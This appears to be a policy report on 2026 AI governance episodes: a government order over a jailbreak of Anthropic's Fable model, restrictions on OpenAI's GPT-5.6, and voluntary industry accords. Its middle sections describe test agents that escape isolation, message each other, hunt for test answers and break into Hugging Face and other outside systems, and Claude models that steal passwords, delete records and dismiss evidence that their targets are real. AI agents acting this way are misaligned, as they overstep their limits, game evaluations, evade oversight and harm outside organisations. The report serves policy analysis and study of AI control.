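The government's security case was stronger than it may seem in hindsight. Anthropic itself had said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for the general public, and Fable was a Mythos-class model with added safeguards. If those safeguards had failed badly, hundreds of millions of people would have had access to the abilities that Anthropic had been restricting. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, wrote that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon." He said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that export controls were a reluctant last resort.

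The White House also acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Albergotti (2026), *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Anthropic says that officials never raised this when discussing the jailbreak with the company. Still, the suspicion would help explain why the order banned foreigners, since such a ban makes sense against Chinese spies but does nothing about an American criminal with a jailbreak.

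Officials were at least as angry about the company's conduct. One told FOX Business that Anthropic had shown "recklessness," and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had "moved to fix or pause access" when it heard of the problem. The complaint is partly fair, because Anthropic had long urged everyone to take such risks seriously. A pause of a day or two would have hurt the company, but far less than the shutdown did. Anthropic's side replies that it never refused to fix anything and that officials gave it a deadline without details.

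Anthropic's main defence was that the finding was narrow. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company distinguished the finding from a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once. It said nobody had found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of testing, some of it by the American and British governments. It also argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow gaps, so if governments recalled models over them, releases would halt across the industry.

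Anthropic's later tests supported this. It reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable. Every model it tried, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. If so, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing new. Anthropic was testing its own product, but one outsider, Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, agreed with the conclusion after reading Amazon's report, which Anthropic had given her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what they had found.

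Other security specialists objected to withdrawing the models. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, led an open letter arguing that the withdrawal hurt defenders more than attackers, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). The letter's backers included executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos.

It is also unclear why the government singled out Anthropic. An administration official told Axios that no other model surpassed the bar set by Mythos. Ten days after the order, OpenAI released an update to its own hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which scored 85.6 per cent on a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 had scored 83.8 per cent, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). A two-point lead on one test is weak evidence of real danger, but it is hard to reconcile with the official's explanation.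 Sacks denied that the order had anything to do with Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon, but Pete Hegseth, the Defense Secretary, publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right.

### Congress and the missing process

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). They asked what technical evaluations the order was based on, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and who could decide to restore access. They also asked whether officials had first given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem.

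At a House hearing in July, covered by S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, said that no interagency review had taken place and that an is-informed letter did not need one. Asked about Jassy, he said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members pressed him on who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing centre. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies.

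Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power. Days before the order, Amodei had argued in an essay that officials should be able to block a model if outside assessment showed unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. In its statement of 12 June, the company repeated the point and asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." The company was right to ask for this, even if officials were right to be alarmed. When the government sends a private letter that gives no evidence, the developer has to guess what to fix, and nobody else can judge whether the danger justified the order.

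### What ended the restriction

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many specialists say no developer knows how to build.

Lutnick made the first concession on 26 June. In a letter quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), he cited "significant progress" and let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to more than 100 American institutions listed in an annex. He did not mention Fable. Mythos, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, presumably because the government knew exactly who would use it. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned the next day.

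In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. That figure covers only one jailbreak technique, so it is weak evidence that the classifier will block new ones. The classifier also blocks harmless coding work more often than before. When it blocks a request, Fable refuses and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

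CAISI also tested the safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new ones were "extraordinarily strong." If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that the government had just treated as a national security threat.

Anthropic also made four commitments. It would give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary standard for the industry. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a way to score jailbreaks by four criteria:

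- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily other people could find it

The scale's first criterion is sensible, but it adopts Anthropic's position in the June dispute, because a jailbreak that reveals only what weaker models can already do would score low.

So instead of unbreakable safeguards, the government settled for a fix for one technique and a closer view of Anthropic's future models. The closer view probably mattered more to officials, who had complained from the start that the company would not listen. Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5," according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

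### OpenAI and GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing officials its next model, GPT-5.6, since before the Anthropic order. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to limit the launch to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the government had never before asked an American developer to restrict a model before release, and that it did so because of the model's "Mythos-like" ability. Altman told his staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer," according to a memo quoted in a CNN report carried by Hiru News.

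The limited launch followed on 26 June, and the limit was fairly clearly the government's idea. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that the company was acting at the government's request and that such a process should not become the long-term default. In a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and said that OpenAI had been planning an open launch. OpenAI also said that it was releasing the model in phases partly because tests cannot capture every way of misusing a model, even though GPT-5.6 had not crossed the critical threshold for hacking in the company's safety framework.

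CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light, and OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July. But "no such permission is required or granted," a White House official said in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), adding that decisions on timing and scope were entirely up to the companies.

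This was legally correct, since OpenAI had received no order. But Kessler described the pressure companies faced in practice at the July hearing, when Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. He said this after GPT-5.6 had launched, so it doesn't establish what officials told OpenAI in June, but it shows that Kessler, the head of export control, saw the Anthropic order as a reason for other companies to volunteer.

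Sacks had defended that order, but after the request to OpenAI he warned that the country would abandon its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril," according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

### Who chose the customers?

On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use new frontier models before general release (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Until then Anthropic had chosen the members of Glasswing, and OpenAI had chosen those of Daybreak, its equivalent. Quartz (2026), summarising the report, said companies would need approval from a central government body, under a new programme called Gold Eagle, before they brought a partner into a launch. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private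 companies' releases, and the White House described participation as voluntary.

The denial does not fully answer the allegation, because CNBC's sources were talking about who gets early access, and a government could control that without approving the release itself. Lutnick's letter of 26 June came with a list of the organisations that could have Mythos 5, which is firm evidence that officials had controlled access in at least one case. But Anthropic was then under a binding order, which ended four days later. The claim that officials dictated access after that depends on unnamed sources.

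Both accounts may be partly true. The executive order invites developers to choose trusted partners together with officials, and after June a developer is unlikely to insist on a partner the government dislikes. It is still unknown what would happen if one did. Fortune (2026) reported that in August the companies agreed to the voluntary framework the order had called for, but that the administration kept the list of trusted partners private. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* later described how little anyone outside the administration knew about the selection. A company left off the list would have trouble finding out why, let alone challenging the decision.

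### The five questions

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who found the danger? | Amazon's researchers, perhaps at the government's request | OpenAI, which showed officials what the model could do |
| Who acted first? | The government | The government |
| Under what authority? | An informal request, then a binding order within hours | An informal request |
| How long did the limit last? | 14 days for approved users of Mythos 5, 19 for Fable 5 | 13 days |
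| Who wrote the standing rule? | Nobody | Nobody |

The government decided that Fable should be taken offline. Anthropic had more influence over the model's return, because it built the new classifier and supplied most of the public evidence about the jailbreak.

The last row could change if Congress acts. For now, Anthropic's commitments apply only to Anthropic, and the August framework is voluntary. The Commerce Department has withdrawn its licence requirement, but Kessler's testimony suggests the department still believes it can treat access to a model as an export, and it could send another developer a similar letter without notice.

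## Who decided after AI agents broke into outside systems in July 2026?

On 11 July 2026, two days after OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to the public, AI agents that the company was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work on a task with little human direction. Nobody at OpenAI had told these agents to attack an outside company. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into other organisations too. These intrusions had victims, unlike the disputed jailbreak in June, but no government ordered either company to restrict a model, and the companies decided for themselves what to stop and for how long.

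### The Hugging Face intrusion

The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI had switched off many of the usual safeguards to measure what its models could do, and it intended each agent to work alone without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents found ways to message each other and get online, then looked for the answers to the test. Chris Painter, president of the nonprofit evaluator METR, later told the Senate that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face, as Yuqing Liu reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026).

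An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the US government had tested before its launch, also took part and copied some private data into a public dataset. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected any other customer-facing models or data, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI (2026) found that the agents had also used accounts on four other services. The harm was modest given how much access the agents had gained.

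Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, stopped it, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI says one of its own security alerts led it to the agents on 19 July, that it linked them to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day, and that it told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July. But Stanciuc (2026) writes in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

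OpenAI could have caught the problem earlier. In late May, about eight weeks before the public disclosure, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The managers who dealt with a related outage on 5 July did not realise what the agents had been doing. They fixed the immediate faults and restarted the tests, and the attack on Hugging Face began within a week.

Some of OpenAI's other incidents became public only because outsiders investigated. Reuters found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, and the company had chosen not to disclose this until Reuters published the story, according to KSL's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI has admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, and that it had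 made only 27 of those cases public.

### Anthropic's four cases

Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. According to its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it checked 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest case dated from April. Anthropic had identified all three cases by 24 July, notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. By then it had made contact with two of the three, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

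In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. According to Anthropic's later assessment, the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another, Claude Mythos 5, one of the two models the Commerce Department had restricted in June, published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen passwords to get into a security company's database. In the third, an internal research model broke into one company's application and stopped when it identified the target as real.

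The review missed a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic found it in August while gathering records for METR, and disclosed it on 9 September, about eight months after it happened. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Unless another developer runs a similar search, neither the public nor a regulator can tell whether that developer has had fewer incidents or just hasn't looked for them.

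Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said the cases were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its developer intends. A misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet, although Claude's instructions said they were not. In September Anthropic withdrew much of that defence, saying it now thought its models had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real and had been reckless in pursuing their task. The revision is to the company's credit, but its first, more favourable explanation had stood for six weeks, during which nobody outside the company had the evidence to challenge it.

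### What the companies changed

OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July and took the research model out of use. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. The company now requires automated monitoring of its most capable models' written reasoning whenever it trains or tests them with software tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

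OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of how the monitors would handle a different incident, because OpenAI improved them using what it learned from this one. OpenAI also had good monitors in July but did not run them on this test.

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July. It has since added monitoring, tightened the isolation of its test environments, and set conditions for outside firms that test its unreleased models without safeguards. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, two newer models still took severely harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, down from about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. Some of the new monitors would have missed the original case because they accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing was real.

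Both companies brought in METR to investigate, and OpenAI also brought in Redwood Research. METR's 91-page report on OpenAI was based on only partial access to the company's data. Anthropic has promised METR broader access, including to staff, for an initial eight weeks.

### Congress and the courts

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry on 10 September. According to Axios, he wrote to Sam Altman with 16 questions to answer by 1 October, called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless," and complained that the company had redacted important details from its report. The same day, Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about OpenAI's models (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI*, 2026). Both letters were informal requests.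 There appears to be no public record of OpenAI's answers to Hawley.

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September. He said he had invited Altman, who declined. Hawley argued that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, thought existing negligence and consumer law might cover some of that damage, but wanted Congress to consider strict liability, which would make a developer pay for certain serious harms even if it had been careful. Senators from both parties worried that slowing down would help China. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that a government as controlling as China's would tolerate rogue agents.

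The day before the hearing, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed the first lawsuit, suing OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law. It wants a court order forbidding the company and its agents to enter other people's systems without permission, not damages. LASST relies partly on a state law, in force since January, that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm," according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit." LASST may struggle to show it has the right to sue, since the agents hacked Hugging Face, not LASST.

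California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued it on 16 November, almost four months after the disclosure. He alleges that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safety practices, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares. He also says OpenAI answered the subpoena mostly with public information and redacted documents.

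OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major developer has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic's cases partly support that reply, and Meta has also disclosed a testing incident (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). But the reply doesn't address the claim that OpenAI misled people.

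Bonta is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, although courts can count violations in ways that produce much larger totals. The order he wants matters more, because a judge who granted it could restrict how a company tests models internally, which no American AI law clearly allows an official to do.

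As of early December 2026, no authority is publicly known to have issued a binding order restricting either company's models or tests because of the intrusions. Bonta's subpoena was compulsory but demanded only information. Both lawsuits were still awaiting a judge's decision.

There is also no public sign of an incident report or enforcement under the new AI laws. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but losing control of a model counts as one only if someone dies or is injured. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Such reports are confidential, so OpenAI might have filed one under that clause. In Europe, the Commission could not enforce its rules for these models until 2 August, and the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack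 was never on sale there.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, the day LASST sued. Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", and he told federal agencies the same day to start using the term.

The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

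1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it hacks into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks that those controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from everyone above.

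The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord leaves room to turn these measures into law later, but it creates no legal duty or penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing," according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

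It is unclear whether the intrusions led to the accord. Basu presents the accord as Washington's response to a run of safety failures, and its clause about hacking fits that view. The signatories described its purpose more broadly. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said it was meant to assure Americans that the technology was trustworthy.

The signatories also disagreed about how much they had achieved. David Sacks, by then advising Trump on AI, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to the president's leadership. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed but called the accord only "a start." Amodei's view is easier to defend, because OpenAI already had much of this structure in July. Its board had a Safety and Security Committee, and the company had monitors that could have caught the agents. But nobody with the power to stop a dangerous test noticed that the monitors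 weren't running on it. The accord's second layer would address that if a company took it seriously, but nobody outside the company has the authority to check whether it does.

### Why was there no order this time?

In June the government issued a binding order within about a day of a disputed jailbreak. No official appears to have explained publicly why the July intrusions, which did more demonstrable harm, led to no similar order.

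The law may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. Export controls restrict who can receive a technology, and the problem in July was what the models did during OpenAI's own tests. Barring foreign customers would not have made those tests safer. But the June letter to Anthropic had covered the company's own foreign engineers as well as its customers. The Commerce Department could have sent OpenAI the same letter about GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on public sale and had taken part in the attack. That would have been a poor remedy, but a poor fit with the law had not prevented the June order.

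The type of threat probably mattered more. In June officials feared that foreign spies or criminals would use a model that was already on sale, and believed every hour of delay increased the danger. By the time the public heard about OpenAI's agents, the attack was over and the company had shut down the model mainly responsible. Anthropic had stopped its hacking tests a week before it published. Both companies had paused before anyone in government publicly asked them to, whereas in June officials had complained that Anthropic would not pause.

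The administration disliked Anthropic and had a better relationship with OpenAI, so critics of the June order would first point to politics. But the response to Anthropic's own intrusions suggests that dislike was not enough to prompt an order. At the end of July, the company admitted that Mythos 5, the same model the government had taken offline seven weeks earlier, had attacked real systems. Officials had a legal theory and a political target, but they are not known to have issued an order. Basu was still describing Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman" two months later.

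The broader political climate may also have played a part. The June order had annoyed security specialists, members of both parties and some of Trump's own allies in the technology industry. By September the president was promising not to "stifle" AI. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar wanted a binding ban on superintelligence, but that would take an act of Congress. The most likely explanation is that the intrusions didn't look like a foreign threat, the companies had acted first, and the administration was reluctant to have another fight. The evidence is circumstantial, and the June order is the only case to compare with.

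### The five questions

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's four cases |
|---|---|---|
| Who found the danger? | Hugging Face detected the attack, and OpenAI traced it to its own models | Anthropic |
| Who acted first? | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Under what authority? | The companies' own choice | The company's own choice |
| How long did the limit last? | More than five weeks for the largest planned training run, still on hold on 26 August | Unclear. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on 23 July |
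| Who wrote the standing rule? | OpenAI, for itself. The accord is voluntary | Anthropic, for itself. The accord is voluntary |

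## When have AI companies held back on their own?

AI companies have held back several times when no law required it. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped their hacking tests in July 2026, but only after their models had broken into other people's systems. Companies have also restricted models before any harm occurred. The best-known case is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale. In November, Anthropic went further and delayed training, paused releases and limited its own use of new models.

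### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities and working out how to exploit them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic feared that attackers would soon have similar tools, and it wanted to give defenders a head start.

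On 7 April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It offered participants up to $100 million in free usage, after which they would pay, so it was giving up most, but not all, of the market for the model.

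The White House soon wanted a tighter limit than Anthropic did. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that in late April officials told the company they opposed giving about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. Officials reportedly worried about security and about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve them all. "Compute is not a constraint," a spokesperson replied in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). On 2 June, after several weeks of work with its partners and the government, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic had restricted the model by choice, but by then it was discussing with officials how far to relax the restriction.

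Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that general release of such abilities would need highly robust safeguards, which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later, Anthropic put Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, on general sale. The government's testers later thought well of those safeguards, so the release may have been reasonable, but Anthropic alone had decided that they were ready. It also expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, so its restriction could at most give defenders some extra time.

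### Amodei's case for slowing down

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry should slow down. One of his two reasons was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. He said this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. METR later examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

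Amodei's second reason was the attack on Hugging Face. It had done little damage, but he thought that a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. That is a guess about future abilities, and the essay offers little support for the dates. It is easier to accept his more general point that the damage was small partly because the agents' abilities were still limited.

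In 2023, Amodei had seen little sense in a pause because researchers could learn little about the dangers of later models from that year's weak ones. He now argued that they could learn a great deal from existing models, and that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. According to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei by the end of the day, although Nvidia's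 Jensen Huang had dissented two days earlier. Agreeing required little of the other companies, since the steps that would slow them down depended on everyone else.

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies said in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace AI development.

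### What Anthropic did in November

On 30 November Amodei announced limits on three stages of Anthropic's work. The first limit postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage saying the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

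The second limit was on release. Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that block misuse, which it said were not yet good enough for more capable models. This pause has no end date. The company had also held back full internal use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

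The third is an experiment in limiting internal use. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Staff can use the new model for other work during that time and can continue capabilities research with the previous one.

Anthropic had been a public company for only eleven days, and its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. A share price can move for many reasons on a single day, but investors evidently did not regard the announcement as a disaster.

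The measures stop well short of a halt. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," because authoritarian states might get there first, the benefits are large and he thinks AI can be built safely. He would rather have Anthropic set an example and let competition for staff and customers push other companies to follow it. But he also wanted a law, with five elements:

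1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside testers licensed by them, would have to test the models.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days at first before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait.
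5. The law would pace the frontier itself, either by capping the computing power used for AI research or by blocking models whose safeguards had not kept up with their abilities.

Amodei prefers the second version of the fifth element because it rewards companies for making their models safer. He would let the government block releases as well as internal training or use, under a defined procedure that prevents "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls." After the export controls of June, Anthropic had an obvious interest in that procedure. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and thinks companies that comply should still be open to lawsuits. Both positions would be costly for Anthropic, so it is harder to dismiss the programme as an attempt to get a convenient law.

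### How much time do these limits buy?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks Anthropic's six-week training delay does very little to postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates a median postponement of only two to three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. The effect can be this small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

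The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the same model if Anthropic keeps to it throughout the period of rapid progress. It delays the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A 60-to-90-day wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. Their agreement with Lifland is weak confirmation because they also used the AI Futures Project's model, and Lifland stresses that his own figures are highly uncertain.

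The estimates also leave out part of what Anthropic was trying to achieve. If it spends the six weeks making its weights harder to steal, the next model will be safer even if it arrives almost as soon. But Amodei had argued in September for an extra year or two, and by these estimates neither his company's measures nor the waiting period he wants in law would add nearly that much time.

Other critics object to the whole approach. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow to 85. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China, resuming only if the talks failed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports Amodei on state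 laws and liability but considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate for superintelligence, so he sees little gain in other companies copying them.

It is also unclear whether the delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a faked pause would probably produce a whistleblower. Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside Anthropic and are better placed than other outsiders to settle the question. Until one of them does, the public has to rely mainly on Anthropic's own account.

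### OpenAI's response

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's essay. In it, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued that AI companies should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Before passing each threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient.

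OpenAI's proposal would measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and set the first threshold according to whether people could still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't give a figure for that threshold or say who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that ignored the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits." This is a harsh but fair description of its present effect, because a limit without a number doesn't yet restrict anyone.

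OpenAI had imposed a more concrete limit on itself in September, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Like the July pauses, this one followed an incident, and OpenAI says it came "at a real competitive cost."

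### How far do published safety frameworks bind a company?

Most large developers have published a safety framework, which sets out the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions the company will take when a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features these frameworks share. It also lists plans to update them periodically, and a company can use an update to loosen a limit it would otherwise have to obey.

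Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the chief executive and a designated officer propose changes to the policy. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the board. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and about once a year an outside firm checks whether the company followed its main procedures. These checks make it harder for Anthropic to break the policy quietly, but neither they nor California's SB 53 prevent the company from changing it openly.

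Some of the revisions to Anthropic's safety policy have been small. The first version required tests every three months. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges finishing one round three days late, and the next version extended the interval to six months. The company said the shorter interval had led to rushed tests, which is plausible. In May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its stricter security standard had to withstand. Later that month, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Claude Opus 4 was about to become the first model to trigger the stricter protections. Anthropic argued that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, which theft by an employee would not much affect.

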